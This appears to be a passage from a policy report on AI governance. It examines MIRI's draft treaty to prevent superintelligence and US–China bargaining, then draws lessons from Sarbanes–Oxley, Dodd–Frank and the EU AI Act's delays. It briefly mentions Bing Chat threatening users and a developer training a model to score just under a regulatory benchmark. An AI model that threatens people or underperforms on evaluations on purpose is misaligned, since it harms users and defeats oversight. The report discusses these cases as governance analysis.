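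Competition continued throughout. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a far stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

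1. The United States and China lead a coalition that other countries can join. Members accept the same limits, and a joint technical body checks compliance.
2. Governments find their AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The coalition also tracks new chips from the factory onwards.
3. Members ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 can go ahead under monitoring, and smaller ones are free. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10^23.
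4. Members prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This includes work on more efficient training, because a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same number of operations.
5. Countries that refuse to join lose access to chips and face sanctions. If they pursue dangerous development anyway, members may go as far as sabotage or military strikes on the facilities.

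The training ceiling is very low by the standards of existing law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the ceiling. People could keep using many existing systems, but nobody could train a new one on GPT-4's scale.

Some arithmetic shows why the chip limit is so small. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. A cluster below the limit is therefore nearly harmless by the treaty's own definition of danger, so inspectors can ignore it.

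The research ban is the weakest part of MIRI's proposal because researchers can take their ideas anywhere, which makes research harder to detect than a data center that draws a lot of power and stays in one place. MIRI proposes several overlapping checks on researchers, including interviews and whistleblower protection, but these would catch a project only if someone talked. The Cambridge councilor who predicted in 1977 that biologists would move to their basements had the same problem in mind.

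None of the five nuclear and ozone treaties gave foreign inspectors a right of entry, which MIRI's agreement can't work without. Rivals have agreed to such inspections before, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. American and Soviet inspectors visited the other country's bases and watched missiles being destroyed. But talks on that treaty had opened in 1981, and they succeeded only after a new Soviet leader dropped his predecessors' objections to inspection.

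Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but concede that the political will did not exist. They also warn that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. It may therefore need lower limits in 2027.

### What each rival would have to gain

Neither government will sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than continued competition. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News after the September summit that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

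An invented example shows what this condition demands. Two countries race for a prize worth 100. The leader has a 70% chance of winning it and the follower 30%. With probability c, the race instead ends in a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. The leader's expected payoff from racing is

(1 − c) × 70 − 100c

and the follower's is

(1 − c) × 30 − 100c.

A treaty ends the race and removes the danger. The countries then share the benefits of safer AI, worth 80 in total.

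| Chance of catastrophe | Leader's payoff from racing | Follower's payoff from racing | Can a treaty worth 80 beat both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 30 | No, they would need 100 |
| 10% | 53 | 17 | Yes, but not with an equal split |
| 30% | 19 | −9 | Yes, even with an equal split |

Some bargain becomes possible once the chance of catastrophe reaches about 7%, and an equal one becomes possible at about 18%. In Tan's race model, the harm from a catastrophe did not affect the comparison between leading and following. It matters here because the comparison is between racing and not racing.

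The relevant probability is the one the leaders themselves believe. ABC News reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%. If the leaders believed that estimate, the two countries would be in the middle row. A president who calls such fears a hoax is in the top row, where no split of the benefits is good enough. Better inspection methods can't change that, though an alarming incident might.

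Disagreement about who is ahead can also prevent a bargain. If each country thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, then at a 10% risk each demands 53, and their demands total 106 when only 80 is available. The political scientist James Fearon gave the same explanation in 1995 for wars that leave both sides worse off. Exchanging test results on frontier models could help, provided each side believed the other's results.

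### Entrenchment and evasion

At a 10% risk, the leader in this example has to receive at least 53 of the 80. A treaty that gives the leader enough to accept can therefore look unfair to everyone else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. India refused to join, partly for that reason, and later built its own nuclear weapons.

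A ceiling on training could have a similar effect. Companies that had already trained models above 10^24 operations could keep using those the agreement allowed, while newcomers could not train equivalent models. China would have particular reason to object if it had to submit its chips to a count under the treaty while American export controls stayed in place. The coalition could answer part of the complaint by giving members access to existing models, much as a fund for poorer countries helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. The leader would also give up the large gains it expected from staying ahead.

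Evasion is the more serious objection. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous weapons program for years afterwards. AI chips are easier to track than germs, because few factories can make the most advanced ones and large clusters need a great deal of electricity. But inspectors would have to account for nearly all of them. On the assumptions above, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a month. If inspectors lost track of 1% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could complete a run ten times that size in the same time.

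This weakens the case for relying on chip counts alone more than it weakens the case for a treaty. A secret project also needs skilled people, electricity and somewhere to use its results, and each of these could expose it. Whether it would be discovered in time depends on how quickly it could become dangerous. Yearly inspections would be too infrequent if that took only a few weeks.

### What governments can prepare before a crisis

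Several parts of an agreement don't require trust between Washington and Beijing. Officials could define "serious incident" now and decide how to count training operations when a developer splits one model's training across many runs. They could do this for national law first and reuse the definitions in an international agreement later.

Chip accounting also has to start early. A government doesn't need another country's permission to require sellers to record who buys advanced chips and where the chips go. Each year without such a register adds chips that someone would later have to find, so this is one of the few preparations that get much harder with delay.

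Inspection methods need years of engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's AI development. These use security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and staff-based methods such as whistleblower programs. Many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. Countries could test them on their own data centers first. The difficult part is confirming what a chip is doing without revealing the model it runs, since neither side will let an inspector take its best company's secrets.

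Drafting text is the easiest way to prepare, and MIRI's draft shows how much can be written in advance. Existing guidelines sped up the nuclear accident conventions, but the IAEA's safety codes did not lead to an early treaty on reactor safety.

The remaining obstacles are political. Leaders have to judge the danger serious enough to give up a possible win, admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable laboratories, and agree on what happens to a country that refuses. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would then have to approve the treaty. Preparation can shorten the work after leaders change their minds, but it gives them little reason to change them.

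After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents. A similar agreement on AI incidents would require much less of each government than a cap on the size of training runs. If the United States and China conclude a binding AI treaty in the next few years, it is therefore much more likely to require warnings than to impose a cap.

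## Whether laws passed quickly take effect and last

A draft written before a crisis can save months, but a hurried legislature may adopt one that has little to do with what went wrong. Scholars have argued about this since Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened auditing and financial reporting rules for American public companies.

Enron, an energy company with fraudulent accounts, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. The House passed an auditing bill the following April, but the Senate had not voted on one by June 25, when the telephone company WorldCom disclosed its own accounting scandal. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure and 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy. The drug law of 1938 took a similar time, 257 days.

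### Old proposals for a new scandal

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examines four of the act's provisions. The act requires companies to have an audit committee of only independent directors and requires their top executives to certify the accounts. It also bars companies from buying many kinds of consulting from their auditor and from lending money to their executives. Advocates had promoted several of these ideas for years before Enron failed, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

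Romano argues that research already available to Congress suggested the provisions would do little good. She reads that research as showing that fully independent audit committees did no better than committees with an independent majority, and that buying consulting from an auditor did not lower the quality of the audit. The loan ban came from an amendment that the Senate adopted without debate. Earlier versions of the bill had only required companies to disclose such loans. The scandals had weakened business and the accounting profession politically, so the groups most likely to point out flaws had little influence.

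The research was more mixed than this suggests. Romano's own list includes a study of 78 pairs of companies, which found that fraud was rarer where the audit committee was fully independent and met twice a year. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the act was unevenly drafted and had not gone through the usual vetting, but argued that it appeared to have improved how companies were run.

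Haste also explains less than Romano implies. She is nearly as critical of the securities laws of the 1930s, which followed a long crisis and years of Senate hearings. Davis (2015) recounts how another law professor, Stephen Bainbridge, made the same charge against parts of the Dodd–Frank Act, which took almost two years. Either slow laws have the same faults, or these critics object to federal control of corporate governance whether it comes quickly or slowly. Romano would rather leave governance to the states and stock exchanges.

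A financial shock doesn't always lead to a law. Romano points out that the stock market crash of October 1987, then the largest one-day fall on record, led to no significant increase in regulation.

### What happened to Sarbanes–Oxley

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and found the Sarbanes-Oxley Act still almost intact. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the research could not establish whether the act was the cause or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

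The most disputed provision was Section 404, which is not one of Romano's four. It requires managers to report on whether their company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and part (b) requires an outside auditor to check that report. Companies complained loudly about the cost, which was hardest on small companies. Congress had left the details to a new audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which issued a strict standard in 2004 and a looser one in 2007. Most companies in a later survey reported annual savings of 25% or more from the change.

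Romano warned that a statute is much harder to correct than an agency's rule. Section 404 supports this, since the regulator could fix its own standard within three years. It also shows that a hurried statute can allow for correction by leaving the expensive details to an agency.

John Coates defended the act before a House subcommittee in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025). In a 2005 survey he cited, 83% of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that the act had increased investors' confidence, but only 33% agreed that it had reduced fraud. He also said there was "no serious debate" that the new regulator had improved auditing, a firmer claim than the review he co-wrote makes. At the same hearing, Allen (2025) testified that financial regulation can have indirect costs that do not depend on a company's size. If so, exempting small companies would not remove those costs.

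The exemptions have still grown. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for the smallest companies, and Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much broader exemption. According to the National Law Review, the SEC estimates that 80.8% of domestic public companies would be exempt, although those companies account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares.

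Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the check, a cut of 58%. At first they would include GE Vernova, which has $144 billion in publicly held shares, because it has been an independent public company for less than five years. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the SEC had not approved the looser audit rules by September 21 and that accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. An agency can therefore exempt most companies from one of the law's central duties without another vote in Congress.

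### Rules that Dodd–Frank required and regulators did not write

The Dodd–Frank Act was Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis. President Barack Obama signed it on July 21, 2010, 674 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Many of its provisions had little effect until regulators wrote the rules the act delegated to them, often with a statutory deadline.

Two years after Dodd-Frank passed, regulators had missed 136 of the 221 deadlines that had come due, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012). The share missed was the same in the firm's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), then fell in its *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and its six-year *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

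| Date | Deadlines passed | Of these, still without a final rule | All required rules that were final |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 221 | 136 (61.5%) | 123 of 398 (30.9%) |
| July 2013 | 279 | 172 (61.6%) | 158 of 398 (39.7%) |
| July 2014 | 280 | 127 (45.4%) | 208 of 398 (52.3%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 61 (22.5%) | 274 of 390 (70.3%) |

These figures understate how often regulators were late, because a rule issued after its deadline moves out of the third column. Counts of the rules also differ. In a 2024 speech, *Accountability in Executive Pay*, an SEC commissioner counted 330 rulemaking provisions, only 148 of them mandatory. Of those, 22 had a deadline of less than a year.

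One of the 22 was section 956, on pay schemes that encourage bankers to take reckless risks. Regulators had to write the rule by April 2011. Thomson Reuters reported that in September 2024 the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, told a House committee that the agencies had to issue the rule jointly and that the Federal Reserve was not ready. A year later the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025).

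When a statute requires several agencies to issue a rule jointly, any one of them can block the rule even after Congress has passed the law. An AI law that required several departments to agree on testing standards would run the same risk. California's SB 53 avoids much of this risk by having developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, though this also leaves the content of the frameworks largely to the developers.

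### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

Some of the main duties in the EU's AI Act were also delayed, although the EU did not rush the law. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the act.

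The Commission's main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The act sets broad requirements, such as that a high-risk system be accurate and robust, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by spring 2025, but they missed the deadline. Some governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission wanted to reduce companies' costs as well, so the postponement was partly a change of policy.

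Supporters of the delay can argue that a company that must comply before the standards exist may have to redo the work once they are published. Opponents can reply that the delay rewards those who were late and that some of its effects are permanent. Under the act's transitional rules, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool released in 2027 might therefore never have to comply.

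Before lawmakers agreed on the Omnibus, Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, took a third position, that delay cannot repair a design flaw. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, responded to the Italian economist Mario Draghi's call for a pause. In his view, the act will keep falling behind the technology, as it did when ChatGPT appeared, because nobody continuously measures its effects and changes depend too heavily on the Commission.

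The delay can give time to finish the missing standards, though waiting fixes nothing by itself. If the standards are ready well before December 2027, the delay will have made the law easier to follow. If they are late again, companies will have good reason to expect another postponement. The SEC's repeated deferrals for small companies ended in a permanent exemption.

The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, stayed on schedule. The EU had a Code of Practice for these duties that it could finish much sooner than formal standards.

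### How much evidence to wait for

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can change a technology's course while it is new, but they do not yet know its effects. Once the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that legislators are far more likely to err by acting too early. Companies build their business around a new statute and a compliance industry grows up to serve it, so even a bad law is hard to remove. Accounting firms, for example, defend the fees they earn from compliance work. Mistakes in a large market's laws can also spread beyond it. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and people understood only later that the chemicals used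 to meet it could harm their health.

Dickinson and Frazier also object to rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. As developers use more computing power, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will cover ordinary ones. It can also miss smaller models that are just as dangerous, a concern Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on courts, which can apply existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation to AI. Lawsuits also uncover facts that no legislator could have anticipated. Litigation works best for harms like a car crash, where there is a victim to compensate and a company able to pay, and poorly for a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for new systemic risks, so they are less opposed to legislation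 than their paper's title suggests.

The opposing argument is that demanding strong evidence can delay protection indefinitely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." The paper cites similar language in arguments against climate policy in 1990 and against SB 1047 in 2024. Companies also control much of the evidence about AI and may not have to produce it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

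Tobacco and climate change are convenient examples because the warnings about them proved right. The warnings about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated, and Americans lost little when Congress failed to pass a law. Legislators therefore can't tell from past cases whether a new warning is right or exaggerated.

Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. A lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt rules that produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the US federal government had one, an AI safety institute.

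Section 404 is also a process rule, however, and it became the most expensive and contested part of Sarbanes–Oxley. Casper and colleagues are probably right that registering a model costs a developer very little, but their list also includes independent risk assessments, which look much more like section 404.

### Sunset clauses and reviews

A law with a sunset clause lapses by default, so its supporters have to show that it works. Romano recommends such clauses for laws passed in a crisis, and Dickinson and Frazier recommend them for AI laws.

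The record gives only modest support for sunset clauses. Romano notes that Congress created the federal regulator of commodity futures as a sunset agency. Its authorization ran out in 2013, but Congress kept funding it, so the deadline forced neither a serious review nor a closure. A sunset also reverses the effect of veto points, because one reluctant chamber or president can end a law by doing nothing. This would suit people who expect early AI rules to be mistaken, but it would be a serious weakness in a law against rare disasters, because such a law may look unnecessary in any year without a disaster.

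A scheduled review is safer, since the law stays in force whatever happens. Dickinson and Frazier want the statute to specify who will carry out the review, what they will measure and which findings should lead to changes. Romano suggests that the responsible agency review the law after three or four years, or that outside experts do so, because an agency is unlikely to recommend ending its own program.

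Sarbanes–Oxley suggests that such reviews should have limited aims. Researchers could not settle its overall value after ten years and more than 120 studies, so a review of an AI law after three years won't settle that law's value either. It could establish what compliance costs and whether anyone reads the reports. Coates and Srinivasan urge policymakers to design regulation so that its effects are easier to measure. One way would be to introduce a duty for some companies before others.

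The evidence is stronger for letting an agency revise the details as it learns. The audit regulator did this in 2007, and NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA. But the SEC's 2026 proposal relies on the same kind of flexibility, so a statute should also state which duties an agency may not waive.

### Triggers

Legislators could also pass a law now that takes effect only when something measurable happens. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes rules that tighten automatically as models become more capable, including bans that begin at a set milestone. Schrepel would require lawmakers to revise the AI Act once reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a threshold. Dickinson and Frazier favor a "sunrise clause," which delays a duty until, for example, an agency has the expertise to enforce it.

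These are mostly arguments, with little evidence from laws that have used such clauses. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal included a kind of sunrise clause. The high-risk duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, with final dates in case they never were. The Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around.

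A threshold also changes how companies behave near it. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from the auditor's check. The sample was small, but such an increase gives a company a reason to stay just below the threshold. A developer could likewise train a model to score just under a benchmark that would bring stricter rules. Triggers are therefore most likely to work when someone other than the developer measures the model.

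### Incident reports first

Both sides of the debate should find a duty to report incidents the easiest remedy to accept, because it gives later lawmakers the facts that Dickinson and Frazier want them to wait for. Companies have reasons not to volunteer these facts. Casper and colleagues cite standard legal advice that employees should not write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later use the document in court.

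Reported problems may increase at first even if a law is working. After Sarbanes–Oxley, the number of companies correcting their published accounts rose and then fell. Coates explains that auditors initially caught more errors, and companies then improved their controls. Legislators who saw reported AI incidents double in the first year of a reporting law might wrongly conclude that models had become more dangerous or that the law had failed. The same kind of increase could activate Schrepel's trigger.

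Mandatory reporting does not guarantee protection. After five years of mandatory crash reports on self-driving cars, US regulators were still working on rules for how the cars must drive. A reporting law needs a deadline for deciding what to do with the reports, though agencies often miss such deadlines, as they did under Dodd–Frank.

### Better drafts before the next crisis

There is fairly good evidence that an existing draft speeds up a law's passage, at least in the United States. Whether the draft makes the law better depends on who wrote it. According to Romano, Congress relied on the best-placed advocates in 2002, even though others were better informed.

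It would help if independent researchers assessed each provision in advance and published the results alongside the draft. Members of Congress could then check a proposal against the evidence even when they had no time for hearings. Publishing early also lets the industry object while legislators are still willing to listen. Developers will use that chance to weaken the draft, but they may also find real mistakes.

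A draft should also specify as many details as possible and assign each remaining rule to a single agency, which would avoid a deadlock like the one over section 956. Lawyers can check for constitutional problems at the same time, such as the one Germany's parliament created when it overlooked the operators' investments in its hurried reactor law.
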